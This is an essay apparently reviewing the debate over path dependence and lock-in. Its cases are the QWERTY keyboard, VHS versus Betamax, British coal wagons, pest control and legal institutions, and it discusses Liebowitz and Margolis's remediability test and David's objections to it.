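In popular accounts, QWERTY owed its success to a typing contest in Cincinnati on 25 July 1888. Frank McGurrin, a court stenographer who had memorised the Remington keyboard, beat Louis Taub, who hunted for each key on a Caligraph, a rival machine with a different layout. Liebowitz and Margolis searched *The New York Times* for 1888 and 1889 and found that such contests were common and that Remington did not always win. Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, and George McBride typed 129 on one while blindfolded.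 So McGurrin was not the only touch typist, and QWERTY had serious competition.

Puffert pointed out that this misses David's argument. David thought the Cincinnati contest had a modest effect, which came mainly from showing that touch typing worked at a time when schools and manuals taught it only for QWERTY. An office manager who read about McBride typing blindfolded still could not easily hire someone who had learned to touch-type on a Caligraph.

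Liebowitz and Margolis replied that most offices in the 1880s and 1890s had no typists yet, so a maker with a better keyboard could have supplied trained typists along with its machines. They noted that makers were still running placement services for typists in 1923, but gave no evidence that makers offered training in the years when QWERTY took over. Puffert concluded that the case depends largely on how many early typists learned from makers rather than independent schools, which neither side had established.

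Evidence from the 1930s and after fits David's explanation of why QWERTY lasted. According to Time, Remington, Royal and Underwood had all built typewriters with Dvorak's layout but were reluctant to put them on general sale because millions of typists had trained on QWERTY. Most manufacturers later offered the layout, but they had sold only about 1,000 machines by the time of the Chicago school's results. But if the layout's advantage was only a few per cent, we would expect the same poor sales even without lock-in.

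Andreas Reinstaller and Werner Hölzl defended David in 2009 with a history of office mechanisation. The economist Dick Langlois objected in *QWERTY in the Long Run* (2009) that they had misunderstood the dispute, which was about whether the outcome would have been remediable in advance.

### Was the layout an accident?

Neil Kay, an economist at the University of Strathclyde, reopened the question of QWERTY's origins in *Research Policy* in 2013. His *QWERTY and the search for optimality* explains that the typebars hung in a ring and that neighbouring bars tended to jam. With 26 letters and only 44 typebars, some letters had to hang side by side. Kay argues that Sholes chose neighbours that rarely occur together in English. The letters that hang next to each other all fall within the string QAZSXDCFVGBHNJMK, and few words contain QA or FV.

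Kay checked this by searching Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words, for pairs of letters whose typebars were neighbours. He found 146, about one per thousand words. Dvorak's layout on Sholes's machine would have produced 2,358.

An older count seems to contradict Kay's. *QWERTY*, a student paper (Kooperberg, 2015), cites a 1949 study which found that QWERTY uses "close" typebars 26 per cent of the time, against 22 per cent for a random arrangement. The two counts probably measure different things, since Kooperberg's example of a badly placed pair is E and R, which are neighbours on the keyboard but not in Kay's ring of typebars.

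If Kay is right, QWERTY was an excellent design for the machine of 1873. That contradicts the popular story, told by Parkinson (1972) in *The Dvorak Simplified Keyboard*, that Sholes arranged the keys to slow typists down. Sholes wanted typing to be fast. In letters that Galbraith and Kay found in a Milwaukee museum, he discussed how many words a minute each design might reach, and in 1887 he feared failing "for speed [more] than anything else".

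Galbraith and Kay went through about 600 letters and other documents and found only a few minor references to how Sholes chose the layout. They think Sholes and James Densmore, who financed the work, were protecting a trade secret. This is possible, but the two men may also have written little about the layout because they considered it unimportant. After trying the new layout in November 1872, Densmore wrote that it made "little or no difference", apparently meaning to the typist.

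Galbraith and Kay conclude that QWERTY is neither an inferior standard nor a case of path dependence. They have good evidence that it was not inferior on Sholes's machine, but that does not rule out inferiority on later machines or path dependence. David also said that Sholes arranged the keys to reduce clashes, and he argued that the layout stayed after engineers had solved that problem in other ways. Laptops have no typebars, but their keyboard layout can be explained only by reference to a machine that had them.

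They reply that QWERTY survived on its merits. Typists are faster when they alternate hands, and QWERTY makes them do this often. Galbraith and Kay tested the claim on the ten most common pairs of letters in English and the five most common groups of three, and QWERTY did better than Dvorak and several other layouts. Fifteen letter combinations are a small sample, though, and they also report a model of finger movement in which Dvorak does slightly better. The two layouts probably allow similar typing speeds.

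The evidence on the 1890s is therefore incomplete. The alternative was the Ideal layout or something like it. Typists might have found out whether it was faster, but the contests of the time compared champions on different machines, so a win could have been due to the layout, the typist or the mechanism. For a better layout to win, someone would have had to train many people on it, and nobody has established whether any maker tried. The outcome was an avoidable error only if people could have known that another layout was better and a maker could have trained enough typists on it at a reasonable cost. Neither side has shown that these conditions held.

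### VHS and Betamax

The history of the video recorder is easier to settle because both formats had owners who competed in public. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975, with tapes that held one hour. Liebowitz and Margolis report that Sony offered the format to two other Japanese companies, Matsushita and its subsidiary JVC, hoping to make it the standard. JVC was working on its own format, VHS. When the three companies compared machines in April 1976, Sony's representatives thought VHS was a copy of Betamax.

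The important difference between Betamax and VHS was the size of the cassette. Sony's Betamax cassette was as small as a paperback so that people could carry it around. JVC's VHS cassette was larger and held two hours of tape, enough for a film. Matsushita blamed the failure of an earlier machine on its thirty-minute tapes, so it cared more about recording time than portability.

Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Then Matsushita approached RCA, which wanted a machine that could record a whole football game, about three hours. Within six weeks, Matsushita built one that could record for four hours. RCA started selling it in the summer of 1977 for $1,000, and Zenith, which sold Betamax machines under its own name, cut their price to $996. Within months VHS was ahead. By mid-1979 it was outselling Betamax by more than two to one in the United States, and by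 1983 Betamax had 12 per cent of the world market. Every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS by 1984.

The belief that Betamax had the better picture has little support. *Consumer Reports* preferred the VHS picture in two reviews and the Betamax picture in one, and found no difference in a fourth. Running tape faster improves the picture but shortens the recording. The VHS cassette was larger and held more tape, so VHS could run its tape faster than Betamax for a recording of the same length.

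In 1990, Arthur argued instead that the two formats appeared at about the same time with roughly equal market shares, and that luck and corporate manoeuvring gave VHS an early lead, which increasing returns then enlarged. Arthur added that if Betamax was better, the market had not chosen the best outcome. Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger case, at least on the dates. Betamax had a lead of about two years, but this did not lock buyers in. The markets in America, Europe and Japan all moved to VHS, which suited buyers better.

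But increasing returns did affect the contest. Puffert draws on a 1992 study by Michael Cusumano and colleagues, who confirmed that video shops stocked more films for whichever format was more common and that this eventually drove Betamax out. However, the shops came too late to explain VHS's early lead, which Cusumano and colleagues attribute to three decisions. JVC shared the format with several major competitors while Sony went ahead without major partners, the VHS companies quickly built large factories, and JVC chose the longer tape. Manufacturers and distributors then backed VHS partly because they saw others backing it and expected it to win.

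On this account, companies planned their strategies carefully, but the result was still path dependent because different early decisions could have produced a different standard. Liebowitz and Margolis had treated deliberate strategy as an alternative to path dependence, and Puffert objects that the two are compatible. Puffert also suggests that Betamax may have lost because its tapes were too short to record a football game, which was a problem only in the early years. Liebowitz answered in 2002 that VHS's larger cassette was a permanent advantage because it gave a better picture at any playing time.

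Scholars disagree about why VHS won, but this matters little to the four questions. There is no good evidence that Betamax was better for most buyers, so the claim of an avoidable error fails before costs need to be considered. Puffert adds that Arthur never claimed such an error could have been corrected. Liebowitz and Margolis thought a Betamax win would have done no great harm, because Betamax could record for five hours by the early 1980s.

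### Lock-in in the laboratory

Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran an experiment to see whether people get stuck on an inferior product. In *The Quest for QWERTY* (*American Economic Review*, 2009), subjects chose between competing platforms, meaning products that connect their users, one of which was inferior. According to a passage quoted in Klein's *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect* (2009), the subjects never got stuck on the inferior platform in sixty rounds of competition, even when it had a large head start. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets, a phrase that Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes in QWERTY's defence.

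The experiment is good evidence that an early lead alone does not trap people. It is weaker evidence about typing, because nobody in a laboratory session builds up a skill that takes a hundred hours to replace, and no independent schools open to teach one of the platforms. Sixty rounds is also a small sample. If a market got stuck one time in twenty and the rounds were independent, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures in sixty rounds.

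### Two weak examples

Some readers have drawn a much broader conclusion. Club Troppo's blog post *Ideas that might not matter* (2012) finds the evidence lacking in both the keyboard and video-recorder cases, and suggests that the idea of inefficient lock-in might not matter. After reporting the experiment, Klein was convinced that QWERTY effects have no economic significance.

Two weak examples can't show how common third-degree path dependence is. Economists chose these cases because the products were familiar and the stories were easy to tell, not because the cases were strong. Companies were also competing to sell the alternatives to the standard typewriter and video recorder, so these markets were more likely than most to correct themselves. David warned in 1985 that the typewriter story could not show how much of the world works this way, and refuting the story cannot show it either.

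Liebowitz and Margolis had better support for their 1995 claim that nobody had convincingly documented a market that sustained an avoidable error. Under their rule about the burden of proof, this lack of documentation is enough to reject a claim about a particular product until someone produces the evidence, but we cannot infer from it how common such errors are.

### Britain's coal wagons

Puffert offers a stronger candidate from the railways. Until the middle of the twentieth century, British railways carried coal in small, old-fashioned wagons, many of them owned by the collieries. The economist Thorstein Veblen was already mocking them as "silly little bobtailed carriages" in 1915. Larger wagons would have been cheaper to run, but the terminals, tracks and sidings had been built for small ones.

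Historians disagree about how much this cost. Van Vleck argued in the 1990s that small wagons made sense because they delivered coal in the quantities customers needed and avoided expensive road haulage. Scott replied that few customers benefited from small deliveries, and estimated that modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and earned society a return of about 24 per cent on the investment.

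The railways had two reasons not to make the change. They would have saved little until they had replaced a large share of the wagons, so many separate owners would have had to act together. The second reason was legal. In the nineteenth century the government had given wagon owners rights that protected them from exploitation by the railways. By the early twentieth century, these rights meant that the railways had to either carry even antiquated wagons at fixed rates or pay their owners heavy compensation, which made it unprofitable for the railways to scrap wagons that the country would have been better off without.

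Here three of the four questions have reasonably good answers. The alternative was specific, critics had identified the problem by 1915, and the gain was large if Scott is right. A remedy was also possible, since the railways replaced the wagons soon after the state nationalised the railways and the mines following the Second World War. But Scott did not estimate the cost of changing the law and the ownership of the wagons. For this reason Puffert does not call the case third-degree path dependence, but still counts it as a failure of both the market and the institutions around it.

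Scott found much larger gains than Van Vleck mainly because Van Vleck assumed that the regulations and the ownership of the wagons would stay the same, while Scott allowed them to change. So whether the wagons were an avoidable error depends partly on whether we treat the law as fixed or as something people at the time could have changed.

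## The objection that the test defines lock-in away

Britain's small coal wagons wasted money for decades, yet they may pass the remediability test, because changing the law might have cost more than new wagons would have saved. Puffert thinks this counts against the way Liebowitz and Margolis use the test, because if the wagons are only second-degree path dependence, economists are wrong to treat second-degree cases as unimportant. Other critics argue that almost any lasting arrangement will pass the test.

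### What David was trying to explain

David thought his critics had refuted a claim he never made. He wanted economists to take history into account, and he wrote in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (2000) that "an obsession with the spectre of inefficiency" had not motivated his work.

David's definition of path dependence comes from probability theory and does not mention efficiency. An ergodic process eventually stops being affected by its past. A marble in a bowl, for example, comes to rest at the bottom wherever you drop it. On a surface with two hollows, its resting place depends on where it started and what nudged it along the way. David calls processes like this second one path dependent. Lock-in, as he and Arthur use the term, is the marble's entry into a hollow that it can't leave without a push from outside. That hollow may be the best place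 to be, no better than the other, or one that everyone would have preferred to avoid.

David concluded that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure, as he had already argued in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*. Traders who start exchanging goods before prices have settled can end up with any of many allocations, depending on the trades they make along the way. Under standard assumptions, each of these allocations is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. Conversely, a factory that pays nothing for its smoke will pollute too much whatever its history.

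David also complained that the three degrees do not distinguish path-dependent processes from others. A shopkeeper who stocks umbrellas because he expects a wet summer has made a sensible choice that turns out badly if the summer is dry, and this looks much like second-degree path dependence. Liebowitz and Margolis do require that the early choice affect later ones, but they accept that any economy with durable goods meets this condition.

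Liebowitz and Margolis had some reason to read David as they did. He wrote in 1985 that competition led the typewriter industry to standardise on "the wrong system", and he repeated the Navy's claim that retraining typists paid for itself in ten days. Puffert considers the remark about the wrong system a minor part of the article, and thinks David would have argued for market failure much more forcefully if he had meant to. But the ten-day figure is a claim of avoidable error whatever David intended, and Liebowitz and Margolis were right to check it. Their refutation doesn't affect his definition.

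### Could a third-degree error last?

David thought that third-degree path dependence, an error that people could have avoided or could still correct, was close to a contradiction. Suppose everybody knows of a better arrangement, and moving to it would leave a surplus even after the costs of negotiation, contracts and enforcement. That surplus could compensate anyone who lost by the move. Rational people would therefore move, and the bad arrangement would not survive long enough to be of interest. David concluded that such cases must be as scarce "as hens' teeth" unless people behave irrationally.

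David uses the correct definition in this argument, but elsewhere in the article he describes third-degree errors as "irremediable", the same mistake as in Liebowitz and Margolis's abstract.

Liebowitz and Margolis agree that third-degree path dependence is rare. They present this as a prediction about markets, but David thinks it follows from their definitions. If serious lock-in includes only situations that rational people would already have left, an economist who assumes people are rational will never find any.

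But David describes the category too narrowly. He assumes that everyone now knows about the better arrangement, while Liebowitz and Margolis require only that someone could have known about it. They also count missed opportunities that no longer exist.

Their Hicks-Kaldor standard also doesn't require the winners to compensate the losers. A change may produce a surplus and still not happen, because the losers can block it and don't believe promises of compensation. Is their distrust a cost of making the change, or is it the reason the market has failed? The same question arises for every obstacle to change.

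### The charge of circularity

Critics worry that the test leads to an argument like this:

1. People stay with an arrangement although another would be worth more to them.
2. Something must be stopping them, such as the expense of finding one another, agreeing on terms or changing a law.
3. Overcoming this obstacle would cost something, so we add that to the cost of switching.
4. Rational people take a gain when they can. These people have not switched, so the full cost of switching must be greater than the gain.
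5. The arrangement is therefore efficient.

The argument applies equally to a keyboard, a railway gauge or a bad law, and no evidence can count against an arrangement as long as it lasts.

In 1999, the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey asked why, if a better keyboard existed, an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt it. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, replied that this amounts to saying that markets cannot fail because they would correct any failure. He accused Liebowitz and Margolis of the same circular reasoning.

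The trouble is in step 4, which infers the cost of switching from the fact that nobody has switched. An independent measurement might show that the cost was smaller than the gain, and the arrangement would then fail the test. Liebowitz and Margolis used both approaches. They drew on Strong's study of government typists, which measured what retraining cost and achieved. But when they asked why employers would have turned down a return of 2,200 per cent a year, they were reasoning from the fact that nobody had switched. A huge unclaimed profit is a good reason to recheck the figures, but it doesn't prove that the market got the keyboard right.

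Quality is easier to measure independently for some products than for others. Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, a review sympathetic to Liebowitz and Margolis, points out that anyone can measure a typist's speed and accuracy without looking at typewriter sales. Buyers of video recorders cared about picture quality, playing time, cassette size and durability, and we learn how much each mattered mainly from what they bought. If we also use sales as evidence that the market chose well, circular reasoning is hard to avoid.

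Williamson, whose criterion Liebowitz and Margolis adopted, had a similar dispute with the economist Gregory Dow about why worker-controlled firms are rare. In *The labor-managed firm, Oliver Williamson, and me*, Dow (2021) recalls that Williamson attributed their rarity to inefficiency, while Dow thought market failures might be responsible. Rarity fits both explanations, so other evidence has to decide between them. If these firms are inefficient, we would expect many to fail. If workers cannot raise the money to start them, we would expect few to start but those few to survive about as well as other firms. Dow cites research on both points, including a study of failures in Uruguay and another of why so few worker-controlled firms enter British manufacturing.

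Williamson accepted part of the criticism. In *The Logic of Economic Organization* (1988), he wrote that reasoning about transaction costs (the costs of making and enforcing agreements) "had its origins in a tautology", and added Coase's joke that a tautology is "a proposition that is clearly right". But we can't use a tautology to judge which of two arrangements is better until we add facts about what each costs.

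Williamson's remediability criterion presumes that an arrangement is efficient, but critics can rebut that presumption with facts. Dow tries to do this by looking for policies on worker-controlled firms that would yield net social gains. Williamson's answer to the circularity charge is good as long as critics have a real chance of succeeding, which they don't if the failure to adopt a proposal always counts as proof that it was not feasible.

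### One valley, several verdicts

Pest control is a case where the verdict depends on how we treat the cost of coordination. Puffert describes research by Cowan and Philip Gunby on farmers' choice between spraying chemicals and relying partly on insects that eat the pests. Spray drifts between fields and kills the useful insects, so a farm often can't give up spraying unless its neighbours do too. Persuading them all may cost too much.

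Suppose all twenty farms in a valley spray. Each would gain £1,000 if they all stopped, for a total of £20,000. But each farmer has to make a separate agreement with each of the other nineteen, and those 190 agreements would cost £28,500 at £150 each.

Liebowitz and Margolis would count the £28,500 like any other cost. Stopping would then leave the valley £8,500 worse off, so they would call spraying efficient. A critic could say that the high cost of agreement is the market failure, and that it is costing the valley £20,000. Both sides accept the same figures, but Liebowitz and Margolis use "inefficient" for an error that people could feasibly correct, while the critic uses it for a loss that the farmers would avoid if they could coordinate cheaply.

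The £28,500 is also the cost of only one way of reaching agreement. A county pest board might hold a vote and inspect the farms for £4,000. If the county had to pass a new law to set up the board, at a cost of £30,000, the total would rise to £34,000. If the law served ten such valleys and each paid a tenth of the cost of passing it, the total for this valley would be £7,000. The farmers might also have reached agreement earlier, when the valley had only three farms.

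| How the farmers coordinate | Gain from not spraying | Cost of coordinating | Net gain | Verdict if coordination counts as a cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 private agreements | £20,000 | £28,500 | −£8,500 | Efficient |
| County board under an existing law | £20,000 | £4,000 | £16,000 | Avoidable error |
| County board under a new law, for this valley only | £20,000 | £34,000 | −£14,000 | Efficient |
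| County board under a new law, shared by ten valleys | £20,000 | £7,000 | £13,000 | Avoidable error |
| Three agreements when there were three farms | £3,000 | £450 | £2,550 | Avoidable error, if anyone could have known |

So even someone who always counts coordination as a cost can reach either verdict, depending on which ways of coordinating they consider and how many valleys they include.

David complained that Liebowitz and Margolis had ignored Williamson's distinction between remedies that people arrange privately and remedies that the state provides. A board may be able to do what private agreements cannot. Liebowitz and Margolis had written that problems private action can't solve may have no other remedy either. They may be right about a particular board, which could ban the wrong chemical or favour the largest farms, and the £4,000 would have to include those risks. But someone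 has to examine the board before ruling it out.

David also noted that getting out of a bad arrangement is usually a different problem from avoiding it. At the start, three farmers could have settled the matter for £450, and newcomers would then have had a reason to use the same method as their neighbours. An analyst who looks only at the valley today would miss that opportunity and find that spraying passes the test when private agreements are the only remedy considered. The rule about past opportunities covers this case, provided the three farmers could have known about using insects.

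### Who has to prove what

The two sides also disagree about who should produce the evidence. Liebowitz and Margolis expect it from anyone who alleges a market failure, though they do not claim that the world is optimal. David thought this put the burden on the wrong side, because once an economist has shown that increasing returns were at work, through network effects or learning, economic theory no longer gives any reason to expect the market to choose the best option. He would require those who say the outcome was efficient to work out the best possible outcome and show that the actual one came close.

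That demand is very hard to meet, as David acknowledged, because it means modelling a world that never existed. He preferred more modest research, in which a historian finds a moment when several lasting paths were open and shows that whoever determined which one was taken was not thinking about the consequences that interest us now.

The answer tends to depend on who has to supply a complete comparison, since usually neither side can. David is right that we can't presume a market with increasing returns reached the best outcome. That alone doesn't justify replacing the outcome, and anyone who proposes to replace it has to say with what and at what cost. Liebowitz and Margolis's rule is reasonable for such proposals. But a historian who only wants to know whether a market's outcome was good has no reason to start by assuming that it was.

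Klein (2007), in *Paul David on Path Dependence*, found David's later response to his critics "surprisingly weak and tentative", and noted that the facts of David's examples remained in dispute. Those disputes weaken David's evidence that bad lock-ins are common, but they do not affect his objections to the test.

Lewin thinks the argument is really about policy. Both sides reject the textbook ideal of perfect competition. David resembles the Keynesians, who look to government when markets fall short, while Liebowitz and Margolis resemble Austrian school economists, who doubt that government would do better. Lewin thinks the two sides often talk past each other because neither fully recognises this.

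### Winners and losers

Liebowitz and Margolis's test also leaves out who gains and who loses. Puffert points out that the three degrees don't account for the rewards to the owner of a winning standard. If VHS and Betamax had been equally good, VHS's victory would have been first-degree path dependence, but JVC would still have won the market at Sony's expense.

Some people can lose even when the outcome improves, as the adopters in Arthur's table did when a sole owner rescued technology B and charged as much as possible.

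David thought economists should care about such results because market rivalries matter to the companies' owners and employees, and because the structure of an industry may affect how much it innovates later. The same kind of feedback can also shape how income and wealth are distributed. His example was Microsoft, whose position in the web browser market was then attracting intense interest from the business press and the US Justice Department. Most people following that dispute cared about more than which browser offered the better return on investment.

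Liebowitz and Margolis stated their standard openly, and it suits the question they were asking. But a finding that a change would bring a net benefit does not give the people who would lose by it a reason to accept it.

### Losses that nobody could foresee

Puffert argues that the cases cited by proponents of path dependence typically involve imperfect foresight. Kenneth Arrow made a similar point in his 1994 foreword to Arthur's collected papers, writing that Arthur's approach applies where "expectations are based on limited information". Liebowitz and Margolis classify such cases as second-degree at most, and therefore not inefficient. They accept that explaining these cases would require "the history of our ignorance", but they think economics already deals with them adequately.

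Railway gauges show how large such losses can be. Most of the world's railways now use Stephenson's gauge, but North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s, and Australia and Argentina still had three regional standards each when Puffert wrote in 2008. Many early builders wanted only to serve local traffic and did not foresee how important long-distance traffic would be. Others chose a broader gauge to fit more powerful locomotives, but changes in locomotive design soon removed most of the advantage. Puffert attributes the resulting cost mainly to this lack of foresight and does not consider it a market failure.

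Spain's rail gauge differs from France's, and the difference became more costly as Spain's economy joined the rest of the European Union's. The estimated cost of conversion, $5 billion, was enough to prevent it. If Spain was right not to convert, the gain from converting must have been less than $5 billion, but it could have been $4 billion or almost nothing. The remediability test doesn't distinguish between these cases. An arrangement passes whenever the loss from keeping it is smaller than the cost of leaving it, so the more an arrangement costs to leave, the larger the loss it can cause and still pass.

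A comparison of that kind also leaves out what people have already spent coping with the arrangement. David observed that people rarely let a bad choice become disastrous, because they keep patching it. At the end of the 1990s, companies and governments were repairing old software that stored years as two digits and might malfunction in 2000. David put the cost at about $300 billion. McCloskey thought this was small compared with what India could gain by adopting American practices, while David compared it to a decade of foreign investment in emerging markets.

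Patching old software is usually cheaper than starting again, so each repair looks like a sensible investment. David objected that this accounting treats the existing system as unavoidable at every stage, and he wanted economists to add up the costs along the whole path. But to calculate the loss, they would also need to know what the other path would have cost, the kind of estimate he had found so hard to make.

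## Does a test made for markets apply to law?

Liebowitz and Margolis developed their test for markets, and they acknowledged in their 1998 encyclopedia entry that economists know less about choices made elsewhere. The test, which they applied to the keyboard, may seem to suit old statutes because legislatures patch them much as companies patch old software.

### Nobody owns a better law

In a market, someone can usually profit from undoing a bad lock-in, as the owner of technology B could, but nobody can do this with a statute. A lawyer who drafts a better rule on food labels cannot patent it, subsidise the first people to live under it and then charge the rest.

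Liebowitz and Margolis looked for people in public life who might act as entrepreneurs do in markets. Politicians do to some extent, since a better law may win votes, but a vote has no fixed dollar value. In the courts, lawyers who argue new legal theories may fill this role.

A deeper difficulty is that voluntary deals are often impossible in politics. Suppose a despot takes most of what a country produces. Under a milder government, his subjects might produce enough to buy him out and still be richer. But they cannot enforce a contract against a man who controls the courts, so a wasteful regime may last a very long time.

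Liebowitz and Margolis also doubted that judge-made law reliably escapes lock-in. When each ruling builds on earlier ones, courts find it harder than markets to make large jumps from one standard to another. They wrote that if early choices can prevent efficient outcomes even in markets, we should expect a larger effect in law, where precedent has an explicit role.

Only part of the argument carries over to law. The rule about who bears the burden of proof still applies, but the forecast that few arrangements will fail the test does not, because it depends on entrepreneurs who can profit from replacing bad arrangements. Employers' failure to retrain their typists was some evidence that retraining wasn't profitable. A statute's survival for fifty years is much weaker evidence that replacing it wouldn't be worthwhile, because nobody stood to profit from the change.

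### Roe's three kinds of path dependence

The corporate-law scholar Mark Roe (1996), in *Chaos and Evolution in Law and Economics*, argued that competition eliminates very inefficient institutions but leaves much variety among the rest. Which of these survive depends partly on early accidents and partly on problems that people once had to solve, because a solution can stay embedded in a slowly changing institution after the problem is gone. Helmut Kohl (1999), in *Path Dependence and German Corporate Law*, gives the harmless example of a medieval law that entitles the hangman to five shillings in a country that no longer has the shilling or the death penalty.

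Liebowitz and Margolis summarise Roe's three kinds and call them related to their own three degrees:

| Roe's term | Meaning | Nearest degree |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The path is as good as some of the alternatives | First |
| Semi-strong | The path is not the best, but it is not worth fixing | Second |
| Strong | The path is highly inefficient, but people are unable to correct it | Third |

Roe's kinds of path dependence do not exactly match Liebowitz and Margolis's degrees. Roe's semi-strong kind concerns whether a law is worth fixing today, while Liebowitz and Margolis also ask whether anyone could have made a better choice at the start. If a legislature ignored good advice thirty years ago and fixing the law now would not be worth it, the law is an example of semi-strong path dependence for Roe but a third-degree error for Liebowitz and Margolis.

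The word "unable" matters more. If nobody ever had a feasible way out, Liebowitz and Margolis would classify the law as second-degree path dependence and not call it inefficient. They would therefore excuse some of the laws that worry Roe most, depending on why people are unable to act.

Company law provides an example. In some rich countries families control many of the large companies, while in others thousands of small shareholders own them. Bebchuk and Roe (1999), in *A Theory of Path Dependence in Corporate Ownership and Governance*, ask why such differences last despite pressure on countries to converge. Part of their answer is that a country's starting pattern of ownership affects its law by influencing both which rules would be efficient there and which interest groups are strong enough to choose the rules.

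Suppose that families control most large companies, and that a new rule against self-dealing would be worth £100 million to small shareholders and cost the families £60 million in lost privileges. The net gain would be £40 million, but the families have enough friends in the legislature to block the rule. For Roe this may well be strong path dependence. For Liebowitz and Margolis the classification depends on whether a deal is possible. The small shareholders could pay the families £70 million to drop their opposition, which would leave the families £10 million better off and the small shareholders £30 million better off. If they could arrange this cheaply and have not, the old law is an avoidable error. If the families would refuse because they expect a later legislature to take the money back, there may be no feasible deal, in which case keeping the old law is second-degree path dependence.

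### Why laws may be harder to leave than technologies

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) accepted that Liebowitz and Margolis's remediability test is probably the right standard for choosing policies, though not for explaining why societies develop as they do. Liebowitz and Margolis expected avoidable errors to be rare, but Pierson argued that this depended on patents, venture capital and far-sighted investors, and that none of these rewards anyone for improving a country's institutions.

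Pierson thought mistakes last longer in politics than in markets. Government bodies seldom have rivals that can take away their customers. Politics has no measure of success as clear as price, so failures are hard to notice and even harder to trace to a cause. Politicians also care little about the distant future. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined to use political capital on Social Security's long-term finances because they were "some other guy's problem" in 2010. The same reasoning discourages politicians from repairing a bad law, since the drawbacks come before the next election and most of the benefits come after it.

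Political winners can also change the rules of the contest. A party that wins an election may be able to rewrite the electoral law, so a small advantage can grow into a large one. JVC's lead in video recorders, by contrast, brought it sales but did not let it dictate the size of Sony's cassettes.

The American sugar programme, which dates from 1934, developed in roughly this way. The economist Anne Krueger found that it began partly by accident and that politicians, officials and businesses then captured it for their own purposes. Specialists grew up around the programme, and its complex rules helped to keep it going. One programme cannot show how common this is, but it shows that a law can gain defenders who had no part in passing it.

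Pierson's broader evidence is weaker. He cites Theda Skocpol's study of very large American voluntary associations, most of which had enrolled at least 1 per cent of the population at some time. Of forty founded before 1900, nineteen stayed above her threshold for at least fifty years. Increasing returns would keep associations large for that long, but so would members continuing to find them worth joining.

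David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, explained why institutions persist without assuming that politicians are selfish. He found much the same conditions in organisations as in the typewriter's history. Staff have to learn an organisation's codes, meaning its categories, forms and ways of passing on information, and changing the rules for recruitment may upset the rules for promotion. Machines wear out, so their owners regularly get to choose again, but codes work more smoothly the more people use them. Organisations also pick new members to fit the existing roles. The US Federal Reserve still has twelve regional banks because bankers in the main financial centres influenced the law of 1913.

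David concluded that institutions are generally less "plastic" than technology, and that an institution that cannot adapt to its surroundings may collapse suddenly.

Precedent strengthens the effect. Oona Hathaway, in *Path Dependence in the Law*, argues that each court decision raises the probability that the next will take a particular form, another example of increasing returns. David compared precedent to a technology's installed base, the stock of equipment already in use. Just as a technology's owner may pay to build up that base, a company that expects many similar lawsuits has reason to spend heavily on winning the first. *The Path Dependence of the Law* describes a subtler problem. Judges who see nothing new in a case have less need to justify the old rule, so they may fail to notice that conditions have changed.

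Some legal scholars argued that judge-made law corrects itself. An inefficient ruling costs people more than an efficient one, so they go to court over it more often, which gives judges more chances to overturn it. David found this ingenious but unconvincing, partly because judges who want to replace a principle must find another that also makes sense of many earlier decisions. Todd Zywicki, in *The Rise and Fall of Efficiency in the Common Law*, blames strict precedent. He thinks the common law was efficient when precedents bound judges only weakly and several court systems worked side by side, and became less efficient as those conditions disappeared. Hathaway suggests that courts consider relaxing their duty to follow precedent where path dependence is likely to be especially costly.

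### One vote instead of millions of typists

However, a legislature can change a statute with one decision. An ordinary bill in California needs 41 votes in the Assembly, 21 in the Senate and the governor's signature. Replacing QWERTY would require millions of people to retrain, each with good reason to wait for the others.

Pierson concedes the point in a footnote. The British government moved the country towards the metric system, which he thinks would have been difficult or impossible through the market. He adds that switching costs were fairly low and that the main problem was getting everyone to move at once. This concession is important because coordination was the whole difficulty in Arthur's table. A legislature can solve that problem by fixing a date, but it is much worse at dealing with people who know they will lose from the change and have the votes to prevent it.

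Some direct evidence also comes from statutes. Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein studied how American states adopted laws on limited liability companies, a form of business that protects its owners from the company's debts. Liebowitz and Margolis report that the states moved strongly towards uniform provisions, but that the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard. Kobayashi and Ribstein also found more uniformity in areas of law where it is particularly useful. We would expect neither result if states simply copied whoever went first.

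This is good evidence that an early statute need not set the pattern for later ones. It doesn't show that the states settled on the best version, and business law may be a favourable case, since states can compare one another's results. A legislature that passes the only law of its kind has no other law to compare it with. Uniformity can also have poor causes. *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting* (Kahan and Klausner, 1996) examines how standard contract terms spread because lawyers learn to use them and familiar terms are more useful, but also because of psychological biases and the interests of the people who choose the terms.

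### Laws that are hard to change on purpose

Some laws are rigid because lawmakers wanted them to be, as Williamson observed of redistributive schemes. Suppose a farm lobby will support a tax reform in exchange for a subsidy. If the next legislature can easily cancel the subsidy, the lobby won't agree to the deal. A critic who counts the law's rigidity as a defect overlooks that it made the deal possible.

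The political scientist Terry Moe, whom Pierson quotes, describes a related motive. A governing party wants to protect its agencies from opponents who may soon be in power. Often it can do so only by giving up control itself, so politicians "purposely create structures that even they cannot control".

Rulers may also gain by binding themselves. After the revolution of 1688 limited the powers of the English Crown, lenders had more reason to trust the government, and David links this to the fall in British interest rates during the eighteenth century. Suppose a king wants to borrow £1 million. Lenders charge 10 per cent if he can rewrite the terms at will and 6 per cent if he needs Parliament's consent, so the restriction saves him £40,000 a year. Once in twenty years an emergency arises in which waiting for Parliament costs £300,000, or £15,000 a year on average. The restriction is worth a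 net £25,000 a year, though anyone who looked only at the year of the emergency would think it a disaster. A 6 per cent loan that the king could rewrite at will is not a feasible alternative, because nobody would lend on those terms.

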